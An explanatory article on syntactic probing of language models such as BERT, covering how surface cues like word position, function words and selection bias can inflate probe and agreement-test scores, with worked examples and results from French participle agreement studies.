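# Shortcut cues in syntactic probing datasets: word position, function words and inflated scores

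## What is a syntactic probing test, and what would a shortcut be?

A syntactic probing test is an experiment that checks whether a language model has learned the grammar of a language. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, either the next word or one that the trainers have hidden. Nobody marks subjects, objects or clauses for it during training. Whatever it learns about grammar is stored as unlabeled numbers inside the network, and probing tests are one of the main ways to find out what those numbers represent.

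*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Of the 147 studies that used probing, 85% reported that they had recovered syntactic information. But 58% of all the results in the review came from BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018, and its close variants, and 69% of the articles tested only English. The 85% figure is also hard to interpret, because a probe can often score well from a word's position or the words near it, without analysing the sentence.

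### From a word to a vector to a label

BERT first splits a sentence such as "The chef with the knives chops the onion" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table that gives a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, which has 768 entries in the standard version of BERT. At this point "onion" has the same vector in every sentence. BERT then adds a second vector that encodes the word's place in the sequence, so information about position is present from the start. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other words' vectors into the vector for "onion", and a small network transforms the result. After a few layers, that vector reflects both the word and the sentence around it. Researchers call the vector at a given layer the word's representation at that layer.

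A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these vectors while the model stays unchanged. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks. It compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

Suppose the property is grammatical role: is this noun the subject of its verb or the object? Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes of this kind on BERT and on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their procedure went roughly like this:

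1. Take sentences from a treebank, a collection of text in which linguists have annotated the grammar.
2. Use the annotation to label the nouns. In the example "chef" is a subject and "onion" an object. Nouns that are neither, such as "knives", stay out of the training data.
3. Run each whole sentence through the model and store the vector of each labelled noun at each layer.
4. Train a separate probe for each layer, here on 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns.
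5. Test the probes on other nouns. With equal numbers of the two labels, guessing would score 50%.

The simplest probe is linear. For a noun with vector *h* it computes

P(subject | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of 768 weights, *b* is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, and nothing else, until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald used a slightly larger probe, with a hidden layer of 64 units between the vector and the answer.

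The resulting accuracy doesn't depend on BERT alone. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as a function of the model, its training data, the probe, and the probing dataset, meaning the labelled sentences used to train and test the probe. Any surface cues in those sentences are part of the dataset's make-up. Belinkov notes that hardly anyone had studied how the size and make-up of the probing dataset affect the score.

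### The grammar of the example sentence

"Chef", "knives", "chops" and "onion" are content words, which mainly carry meaning and include nouns, main verbs and adjectives. "The" and "with" are function words, a small closed class (articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliaries) that mainly marks grammatical structure. Without them, the sentence reads "chef knives chops onion". A reader can still guess who is chopping what, but nothing marks the knives as belonging with the chef.

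A dependency tree represents the sentence as links between each word and the word it depends on:

```
chops
├── chef (subject)
│   ├── the
│   └── knives (modifier)
│       ├── with
│       └── the
└── onion (object)
    └── the
```

Links in the tree do not depend on the distance between words. "Chef" is linked to "chops" even though it is four words away and "knives" is right next to the verb. English present-tense verbs show this link because they agree in number with their subject: the chef chops, the chefs chop. "Knives" is plural and comes between the subject and the verb, so matching the verb to it would give the wrong form. Linguists call such a noun an attractor.

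A sentence's syntactic tree is not directly visible in its string of words. Kulmizev and Nivre (2022), in *Schrödinger's tree*, distinguish abstract syntactic structure from coding properties, the devices that partly express it: word order, function words and inflection. Languages rely on these devices to different degrees. Finnish marks subjects and objects with case endings, while English relies mostly on word order. The coding is also incomplete, so the same string can have more than one tree. In "The chef chops the onion with the knives", the knives can be the tool or can come with the onion.

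A surface cue is a property visible in the word string that predicts the label without a grammatical analysis. Such cues are usually reliable evidence about the grammar. For example, a noun in front of an English verb is very often its subject. On ordinary sentences, it is therefore hard to distinguish good use of cues from knowledge of grammar.

### Agreement tests and minimal pairs

Two other kinds of test do without a probe and look at the model's own predictions. In an agreement test the researcher gives the model "The chef with the knives ___ the onion" and compares the probabilities of two verb forms. The model passes if

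P(chops | context) > P(chop | context).

The format goes back to Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg's *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). They studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, and in most of their experiments they trained the network directly to choose between singular and plural. The task needs no annotation, since the verb in the original sentence gives the answer. They drew about 1.35 million training and test problems from Wikipedia this way.

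Attractors matter because a rule like "agree with the most recent noun" gives the right answer for "The chef chops" but the wrong one for "The chef with the knives chops." "Agree with the first noun" gets both of these right but fails on "Behind the counters the chef chops the onion." Both are word-position rules, meaning they use only the order of the words.

A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the best-known English collection, uses templates to generate 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. They cover twelve areas of grammar, from agreement to the placement of words like "ever". A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The majority choice of human raters matched the labels in 96.4% of cases.

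A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up a cue that happens to recur in those examples, whatever the model does. Researchers now usually run agreement tests and minimal pairs on a finished language model, without training anything on the test sentences. The model can still use a shortcut in these tests, but only one it learned from its own training text.

### How the role probe could succeed without grammar

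One possible shortcut is the rule "nouns before the verb are subjects, nouns after it are objects". It labels "chef" and "onion" correctly in the example, and it should score far above 50% on a dataset of ordinary sentences, because most plain English statements have this order. The rule would mislabel "knives", which comes before the verb and is not the subject. But the dataset contains only subjects and objects, so the probe is never tested on "knives".

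The vectors may well contain the information that the rule needs. A cruder version, "nouns near the start are subjects", needs only the position vector that BERT adds before its first layer. The full rule also requires the noun's vector to reflect where the verb is, which attention can supply. Training adjusts the probe to fit the labels, so if the rule fits them, training does not push the probe towards a better one.

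The rule and the grammar disagree in a sentence with an object relative clause:

"The waiter wants the onion that the chef chops."

There are now two verbs. If the rule uses the first verb, it labels "chef" as the object because the word comes after that verb, although the chef is the one who chops. If it uses the last verb, it labels "onion" as the subject because the word comes before that verb, although the onion is what the waiter wants and what the chef chops. This kind of rule is a shortcut because it relies on surface cues that work on the test data but fails when those cues don't match the grammar.

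In a passive such as "The onion is chopped by the chef", the onion is still the grammatical subject, so the word-order rule gets it right, but the subject is not the one doing the chopping. Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subjecthood*, trained role probes on a multilingual version of BERT in 24 languages. They kept passives out of the training data to avoid mixing up being the subject with being the one who acts, then tested the probes on passive subjects. The probes did not clearly favour either label for these, even at a layer where they separated ordinary subjects from objects well. They were also more likely to classify nouns for living things as subjects than nouns for objects in the same role. The probes seem to have learned a blend of "subject" and "actor". The two mostly coincided in the training sentences, so the labels could not show which one was intended.

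A cue can also come from a word's identity rather than word order. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category (noun, verb and so on), which may succeed by recognising the word. "Onion" is almost always a noun, so a probe that recognises it can give the right answer without using the rest of the sentence.

### Three claims about a cue

The objection that a test "can be solved by word order" might mean that the data contain a cue, that the probe uses it, or that the language model itself uses it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

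We can test whether the data contain a cue, without a neural network, by applying the rule to the labelled sentences and counting how often it gives the right label. If the rule alone scored 90%, for example, we would learn very little about grammar from a probe that scored 92%. The probe might not be using the rule, though, since a probe that identified subjects perfectly would get the same sentences right.

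To find out what a probe uses, researchers need to test it on sentences where the cue and the correct label disagree, and record which one it follows. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald did this for word identity. Chefs tend to be subjects and onions tend to be objects, so they swapped subjects and objects to produce sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". In BERT's higher layers, their probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions. Word identity cannot explain that result, because both versions contain the same words. But the rule "nouns before the verb are subjects" also gives the correct labels in both versions, so the swap alone cannot rule it out, since such a test bears only on cues that it makes disagree with the label.

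A common safeguard has a similar gap. Belinkov describes the control tasks of John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which a probe learns random labels in place of the real ones. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Low selectivity is a warning that the probe may be memorising words. But a probe that relied on word position would still have high selectivity, because the random labels are unrelated to position and the probe would do badly on them.

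A probe's score does not show whether the language model uses the cue, because the model's predictions never pass through the probe. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has any causal role. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list "the model uses this property" among the conclusions that a probe alone cannot support. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much BERT needed it to predict words.

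Evidence about use comes from the model's behaviour, from interventions of this kind, or best from both together. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, combined them. They trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural in BERT's vectors, and then subtracted from each vector *h* the part that lay along the probe's weights *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

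They repeated this with fresh probes until no linear probe could recover the number, then ran the rest of BERT on the altered vectors. Accuracy on the agreement test fell, which is good evidence that BERT uses the number information that a linear probe can find. Erasing number from the subject noun lowered accuracy only up to the eighth layer, and erasing it at the verb's position lowered accuracy only after the ninth. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number information moves from the noun to the verb between the third and the eighth layer, mostly through other tokens in the sentence.

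This result is not evidence about how BERT picks the noun, because a model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would also do worse if it lost track of which nouns were plural. Lasri and colleagues do not use the result to make claims about BERT's syntactic ability. Showing that a model follows a word-position rule would require either agreement tests in which the rule and the grammar call for different verb forms, or an intervention on the position information itself. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in a second place. Intervention experiments are still the exception, and Graichen and colleagues count 81% of the work on syntax in transformers as purely observational.

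## Why does ordinary text contain such cues, and when do models learn them?

Most test sentences come from ordinary text, which is full of surface cues. Some of these cues mark grammar, while others reflect what people tend to write about or how someone chose the sentences for a dataset. Whether a probe or a language model comes to rely on a cue depends mainly on how often the cue fails in the training data and how easy it is to learn compared with the grammatical rule.

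### Function words in 186 languages

In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) measured how regular function words are in 186 languages. They used 339 treebanks from Universal Dependencies, which annotates dependency trees for many languages in one format. They counted every closed-class word except numerals as a function word.

In these languages, function words are few but frequent. For example, "The chef with the knives chops the onion" has six distinct words. Only two of them, "the" and "with", are function words, but they make up four of the sentence's eight words.

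Function words also attach to few kinds of word. Yang and colleagues measured this with conditional entropy, which gives the uncertainty, in bits, about one item when we already know another:

H(X | Y = y) = −Σ p(x | y) log₂ p(x | y)

Here *y* is the item we know, the sum runs over every category *x* that its neighbour can have, and p(x | y) is the share of cases in which the neighbour has that category. Suppose a small text contains "the" 100 times and "chef" 100 times, and we count what kind of word comes next (the numbers are invented):

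| Next word | After "the" | After "chef" |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 75 | 0 |
| Adjective | 25 | 0 |
| Verb | 0 | 25 |
| Preposition | 0 | 25 |
| Conjunction | 0 | 25 |
| Pronoun ("who", "that") | 0 | 25 |

For "the", the entropy is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits. Four equally likely categories can follow "chef", so its entropy is 2 bits. Someone who always guessed "noun" after "the" would be right 75% of the time without reading the rest of the sentence, while no guess after "chef" would be right more than 25% of the time.

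In the actual study, neighbours are words linked in the dependency tree, even if they aren't adjacent, and *y* is a category such as "determiner" rather than a single word. Yang and colleagues averaged the entropies, weighting frequent categories more heavily, and found a lower average for function words than for content words in every language. The annotation scheme may explain part of the gap. Universal Dependencies usually gives a function word one link, to a content word, while nouns and verbs have links of many kinds. In "in the garden", for example, both "in" and "the" are linked directly to "garden".

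The third regularity is position. In the median language, 95% of function words stood at the edge of a phrase, against 58% of content words. The lowest figure for function words was 55%, in Korean. These percentages are rough. Few languages have treebanks that mark phrases, so Yang and colleagues reconstructed the phrases from dependency trees. That method works badly around verbs, and they left pronouns, particles and auxiliaries out of the function words and counted only adjectives and numerals as content words. They also counted "the" in "in the garden" as standing at an edge, because it directly follows another function word that does. They acknowledge that these adjustments rest on assumptions drawn from English. Function words probably occur side by side at phrase edges more often than adjectives and numerals do, so counting them this way may well have widened the gap.

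Even so, a learner can handle many sentences with a list of function words and no syntactic tree. The rule "agree with the first noun that does not follow a preposition" correctly picks "chef" in "The chef with the knives chops the onion", where "agree with the most recent noun" would pick "knives". It also picks "chef" in "Behind the counters the chef chops the onion", where "agree with the first noun" would pick "counters". But it wrongly picks "waiters" as the subject of "chops" in "The waiters want the onion that the chef chops".

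In experiments, people also learn artificial languages more easily when function words are frequent, predictable and at phrase edges. The small models that Yang and colleagues trained on English without function words learned its grammar less well.

### Order, distance and number

Besides putting the subject first, English statements usually keep it close to the verb. Short distances between linked words are common to all the languages that anyone has checked on a large scale. Chen (2026), in *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?*, measured them in 76 treebanks, two for each of 38 languages. For a sentence with *m* links, the mean distance is

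(1/m) Σ |h − d|

where *h* and *d* are the positions of the two words in a link. If the *n* words of the sentence stood in random order, the expected distance would be (n + 1)/3. "The chef with the knives chops the onion" has seven links with a total length of 14, so the mean is 2. Random order would give (8 + 1)/3 = 3. The ratio of the two is 0.67.

In all 76 treebanks the average ratio was below 1, but how far below depended a good deal on the text. Two treebanks of the same language differed in mean distance by about 9% on average, and replacing one with the other reversed nearly 40% of the pairwise rankings between languages. A rule that links each word to a nearby one will therefore beat chance anywhere, but its exact score on a probing dataset depends as much on the source of the sentences as on the language.

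Singular subjects are also more common than plural ones. In the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected for their agreement test, 32% of subjects were plural, so a program that always answered "singular" would be right 68% of the time. Balancing the labels, as in the training data of the grammatical-role probe, removes this advantage but does not remove cues from word order or distance.

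To test how much of agreement these regularities could explain, Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns before the verb, in their original order. Without function words or verbs, it had little information about which noun was the subject. It still chose the right verb form in about 95% of cases, compared with just over 99% for the network that read every word. It did this well because sentences are often short and the verb often comes right after its subject, so a test made of such sentences requires little knowledge of syntactic structure.

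### How a single word comes to predict a label

Other cues enter when people assemble a dataset. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out what even a mild bias in the selection of examples does. Suppose that 200 candidate sentences contain a certain word, and that 100 of them carry label 1 and 100 carry label 0. The person collecting them discards a fraction *r* of the label-0 sentences, perhaps because they sound odd. What remains is 100 sentences with label 1 and 100(1 − r) with label 0, so

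p(label 1 | word) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 0.5 with no discarding, 0.56 if *r* is 0.2, and 0.67 if *r* is 0.5. The formula does not depend on the number of sentences, so collecting more of them in the same way does not change the bias.

More data do make the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test whether an observed share p̂ differs from the share p₀ that chance would give, using

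z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

for a word that occurs *n* times. A word that goes with label 1 in 55% of cases gets z = 1 if it occurs 100 times, which is unremarkable. If it occurs 10,000 times it gets z = 10, which is overwhelming. Function words are the words that occur 10,000 times, and a slight lean is enough to make one of them a reliable cue.

Gardner and colleagues found this in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The words with the strongest statistical link to "leaves it open" were "for" and "to". For "implies", the top word was "there". They then trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 most strongly associated words with the 50 most weakly associated. The strongly associated words raised the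 model's probability for the label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

Gardner and colleagues found the same kind of cue in a purely syntactic task. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the last phrase belongs to the verb, and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to the noun. They took constructions like these from an English treebank and counted how often each combination of verb and preposition occurred with each answer. Many of the combinations that occurred at least ten times favored one answer by a margin close to or above the threshold for statistical significance. So if "with" phrases usually belonged to the verb "chops" in a model's training data, the model could often get sentences like "The chef chops the onion with the knives"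 right from "chops" and "with" alone.

Gardner and colleagues generally treat every correlation between one simple feature and the label in a language-understanding task as spurious. This is a reasonable standard for movie reviews, since "amazing" can occur in a bad review, but it is too strict for grammar. "The" predicts a noun because English grammar requires one, not because of selection bias. They make a similar exception themselves for "have" followed by "of", where the "of" phrase nearly always belongs to the noun. They don't count this cue as an artifact, because the wording practically determines the answer. Their arithmetic still applies to syntactic probing, since a cue in the source text doesn't weaken as the dataset grows.

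### Why held-out data do not expose a shortcut

Researchers usually test a classifier on examples that it did not see in training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this test doesn't detect shortcuts. Some decision rules only memorise the training data, and these fail on new examples. But shortcuts and the intended rule both work on new examples of the same sort, so only examples that differ systematically from the training data can separate them.

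Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they put the shapes in other places, because it had learned the locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller, and nothing in those pictures favoured shape over either of these rules.

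The same is true of a probe trained on most of a treebank and tested on the rest. If subjects precede verbs in the training data, they also do so in the test data.

Geirhos and colleagues add that a model's design affects which cues it can use. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, processes every region of a picture in the same way, so it would not have been able to use location in their demonstration. BERT's design does not prevent it from using word position.

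The best-known case in language comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that inference models relied on word overlap, answering "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The chef and the waiter sang" and "The chef sang", but the wrong one for "The waiter thanked the chef" and "The chef thanked the waiter". In MNLI, the standard training set, they found 2,158 pairs that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence had a negation that the second lacked, so a model could keep the overlap rule and add an exception for "not".

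McCoy and colleagues then generated 30,000 new pairs from templates. Word overlap, or one of two narrower versions of that rule, gave the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four models, including BERT after fine-tuning (further training of the whole model on a particular task). All four were almost always right where the rule was right, but where it was wrong, most accuracies were below 10%. On pairs that only swapped subject and object, BERT scored 0%. Scores this far below chance show that the models were consistently following a rule, whereas scores near 50% would only suggest confusion.

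BERT does well on agreement tests, which require at least some distinction between subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute BERT's errors more to the training data than to the model's capacities, and the errors became less severe when they added sentence pairs like their own to the training set. The grammatical information was apparently available in BERT's vectors, but the fine-tuned model did not use it.

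### Training on two rules at once

McCoy and colleagues had to use existing training data. Researchers later built data in which a cue and a grammatical rule always agree, trained a model on that data, and tested it on sentences where the two conflict.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, made 20 such tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five surface cues. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains "the", while every negative one has neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two. The score runs from −1, if the model always follows the cue, to 1, if it always follows the grammar.

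To test whether more language experience changes which features a model relies on, Warstadt and colleagues trained twelve versions of RoBERTa, an improved BERT from 2019, on 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Most of the models could learn either a surface cue or a grammatical feature when only one of them fitted the labels. When both fitted, the twelve models trained on less data mostly followed the surface cue. The public RoBERTa leaned towards the grammatical feature, but still followed the surface cue much of the time.

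Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small part of the training sentences with ones that contradicted the cue. A fraction of a percent was often enough to tip the balance:

| Words in the model's original training | Share of contradicting sentences at which the grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
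| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1% is ten sentences. The models hardly ever used sentence length, often used the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a", and used capitalisation most of all. On tasks where the cue was the presence of "the", the public RoBERTa was the only model in the study that usually ignored the word even without contradicting sentences.

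The table shows the effect of counterexamples. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, also varied how easily a classifier can extract each feature. They measured this with minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs, when both sides use a classifier that learns as the labels arrive. An easy feature needs fewer bits than a hard one, because the classifier soon predicts nearly every label and the remaining labels take almost no bits to send.

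They began with an LSTM and sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always "the sequence contains a 2", which took about 400 bits. When the true rule was "the sequence contains a 1", which took about 300 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences contradicted the cue. When the true rule was "the first number equals the last", which took nearly 400,000 bits, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the cue.

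Lovering and colleagues built 20 English pairings of a grammatical rule with a cue. In one, the acceptable sentences obeyed subject-verb agreement, and their verbs also happened to agree with the nearest noun. The models had to sort acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The researchers started with 2,000 training sentences, let between 0% and 50% of the data contradict the cue, and recorded the lowest percentage at which a model became almost perfect. The easier the grammatical rule was relative to the cue, the fewer contradicting sentences the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for Google's T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical rule was easier than the cue, the models learned it without any contradicting sentences.

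Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that ease of extraction causes models to favour one feature over another. A causal test would make a feature easier to extract and check whether models then use it more. The pattern seems to extend beyond ordinary fine-tuning, since *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias when models learn from rewards instead of labelled answers.

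These experiments all trained the whole network, while probing leaves the language model unchanged. Their percentages therefore don't apply to probes, but the two conditions plausibly do. BERT's vectors contain position and word identity from the start, while its layers have to compute which noun is the subject. Ordinary text also has few sentences that contradict the rule "nouns before the verb are subjects". So a role probe should rely on the cue, especially at the early layers, where little else is available.

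The outcome also depends on easily overlooked details of the training text. In one common design, a small network learns to turn statements into questions. "The chef does cook" becomes "Does the chef cook?", which fits both "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main auxiliary". The two rules produce different questions from "The chef who can sing does cook". *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses a version of this design with 100,000 ambiguous training examples and 10,000 test examples for which only the grammatical rule gives the correct answer. Its other tasks include choosing whether a verb should agree with its subject or with the most recent noun.

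*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) traced the outcome in such experiments to sentences with one clause in the middle of another, as in "The onion that the chef chops falls". Training text with many of these sentences led models to the grammatical rule. Text in which the extra clause comes at the end, as in "The waiter wants the onion that the chef chops", led them to the surface rule. Mixtures of the two gave unstable results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 copies of the same model on each mixture, with different random starting points. The copies fell into two groups, one that mostly used the grammatical rule and one that mostly did not. A result from one or two training runs is therefore weak evidence about which rule a type of model tends to learn. Warstadt and colleagues had only three models for each amount of text, and a single public RoBERTa.

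### Sentence patterns in larger models

The models in most of these experiments are small by present standards. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for a related shortcut in larger ones. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?", but it also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of word categories and no meaning. Here the sentence pattern is the cue and the model should be using the meaning, which is the reverse of a probing test.

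To study this under control, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model family, in versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training data were facts about pairs such as Paris and France, and each type of fact always came in its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording neutral ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with"), so that it would not give away the topic. Then they tested the models on the same pairs, either in the usual pattern or in one that belonged to another type of fact. For the 13-billion-parameter model the shares of correct answers were:

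| Wording of the prompt | Usual pattern | Pattern from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same categories | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model had learned the facts, but it gave them reliably only in the pattern it associated with the topic. Antonyms made no difference, although they should have changed or destroyed the meaning. The smaller versions behaved much the same, with drops of 0.41 to 0.51 in the first three rows, so increasing the size did not help within this range.

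In the fourth row, accuracy collapsed when the prompts used random words from the right categories, so the sequence of categories was not enough by itself, despite what the Paris example suggests. The antonym prompts changed only key words, and the model may have recognised the rest of the wording, including the function words. If so, the cue that Shaib and colleagues found may be particular words in a particular arrangement rather than abstract grammar.

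Shaib and colleagues also tested models without special fine-tuning, on tasks such as deciding whether a message is positive or negative. With synonyms in the instructions, OLMo 2 fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the pattern came from instructions on which it did not already succeed, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 0.69 to 0.36. On an inference task, Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's model from 2025, barely changed (0.84 to 0.81). They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the data in question. They tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps might well help detect a question that makes no sense.

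## How well do simple word-position rules score on agreement tests?

On some agreement tests, the best word-position rules score as high as the neural networks being tested. The most detailed evidence comes from two studies of French, which followed earlier work on English and a few other languages.

### Early tests on ordinary sentences

Simple word-position rules score well on English text. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found no attractors in 94.7% of the 1.2 million Wikipedia sentences on which Linzen and colleagues had tested their network. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" should therefore score close to 95% on the whole set. For this reason, Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, do not treat overall accuracy as direct evidence that a network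 can find the subject.

The few sentences with attractors are more informative. Linzen and colleagues' network still got 82% right with four attractors, while the version that read only nouns got as few as 16% right. Function words probably explain much of this gap, because the full network also made more errors when one was missing. With a single attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% if the clause began with a word like "that" ("The landmarks that this article lists here are ...") and 25% if it did not.

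The most-recent-noun rule fails on sentences with several attractors in a row, but a first-noun rule can still score well. Kuncoro and colleagues found that the first noun is the subject in about 80% of such sentences. In the rest, the first noun may still have the right number. If it did so half the time, "agree with the first noun" would score about 90%. Their LSTM, trained only to predict the next word, got 94% right with two attractors and 86% with four, so it was not clearly better than this rule. They then tested it on sentences where the first noun no longer predicted the subject, and found that first nouns had inflated its earlier results.

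BERT does better on sentences of this kind. In a Stanford blog post on the same paper, Jia (2019) gives BERT's error rate as 3–4%, whether the sentence has one attractor or four. The figures are not directly comparable, because BERT also reads the words after the verb.

First-noun and last-noun rules should fail on the middle verbs of deeply nested sentences, such as "The chef that the waiters that the cook knows like sings". The first noun gives the right form for the last verb ("the chef sings"), and the last noun gives the right form for the first verb ("the cook knows"). Both nouns are singular, so both give the wrong form for "like", whose subject is "the waiters". *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021) found that LSTM-based models trained on a simplified artificial language tended to show this pattern, doing well on the outermost and innermost parts of nested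 sentences and badly in the middle.

*What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (Linzen, 2018) recommends comparing any model with a baseline that cannot represent syntax. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) had made a similar comparison in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. It used sentences with at least three words between the two agreeing words, and compared an LSTM that read everything up to the second one with an LSTM that saw only the previous four words. The four-word network still got 70% right in English, against 81% for the full network, and 92% in Russian, against 96%. The English figures come from only 41 sentences. Four words sometimes include the noun itself, and other nearby words may share its grammatical number. The full network's accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points when the content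 words were replaced with random ones, so it didn't depend mainly on which words usually go together.

### A French participle that agrees with its object

French has a rarer kind of agreement that makes a harder test. A past participle is the verb form in "has accepted". After *avoir* ("to have"), it normally keeps its basic form, but it takes the gender and number of its direct object if the object comes first:

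| Les | offres | que | le | directeur | a | acceptées |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (plural) | offers (plural) | that | the (singular) | director (singular) | has (singular) | accepted (plural) |

This means "the offers that the director has accepted". The participle *acceptées* ends in the plural *-s* because the offers are what the director accepted, even though the singular words *directeur* and *a* are closer to it.

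Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, collected 68,497 sentences of this kind from French books. (ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that matched surface patterns.) They trained LSTMs and transformers on French Wikipedia to predict the next word, then tested each model on the participle's agreement, giving it only the words before the participle.

*Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (2023), by the same three researchers, reuses these sentences with newly trained models. It adds 27,582 sentences in which a relative clause separates a verb from its subject, as in "Les chats que Noûr aime bien jouent dans le jardin" ("The cats that Noûr likes a lot play in the garden"). On average, 11 words come between subject and verb in this second set, compared with 5 between object and participle in the first.

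Nearly every sentence in the training text contained subject-verb agreement, but only 0.35% contained the participle construction. About a tenth of those lacked participle agreement, which is optional in colloquial French. The transformers had about 127 million parameters and the LSTMs 48 million, so the comparison between them is not quite fair. Both are tiny by current standards.

### The rules and their scores

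Li and colleagues tested five rules in the 2023 study. The table shows each rule applied to the example above, its accuracy on both sets of sentences, and the models' scores from the same study.

| The verb form agrees with ... | Answer in the example | Participle | Subject-verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first noun | plural (*offres*): right | 69.5% | 83.7% |
| the last noun | singular (*directeur*): wrong | 88.6% | 77.5% |
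| the last word marked for number | singular (*a*): wrong | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| the majority of words marked for number | singular (three of five): wrong | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| the noun before *que* | plural (*offres*): right | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| nothing (always singular) | singular: wrong | 65% | 70% |
| *LSTM* | | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| *Transformer* | | 94.6% | 98.9% |

The first four rules come from the 2021 study, in which the LSTM scored 80.8% on participles and the transformer 93.5%. "Agree with the last noun" beat the LSTM by almost eight points, but "agree with the last word marked for number" scored lower on both sets than always answering "singular".

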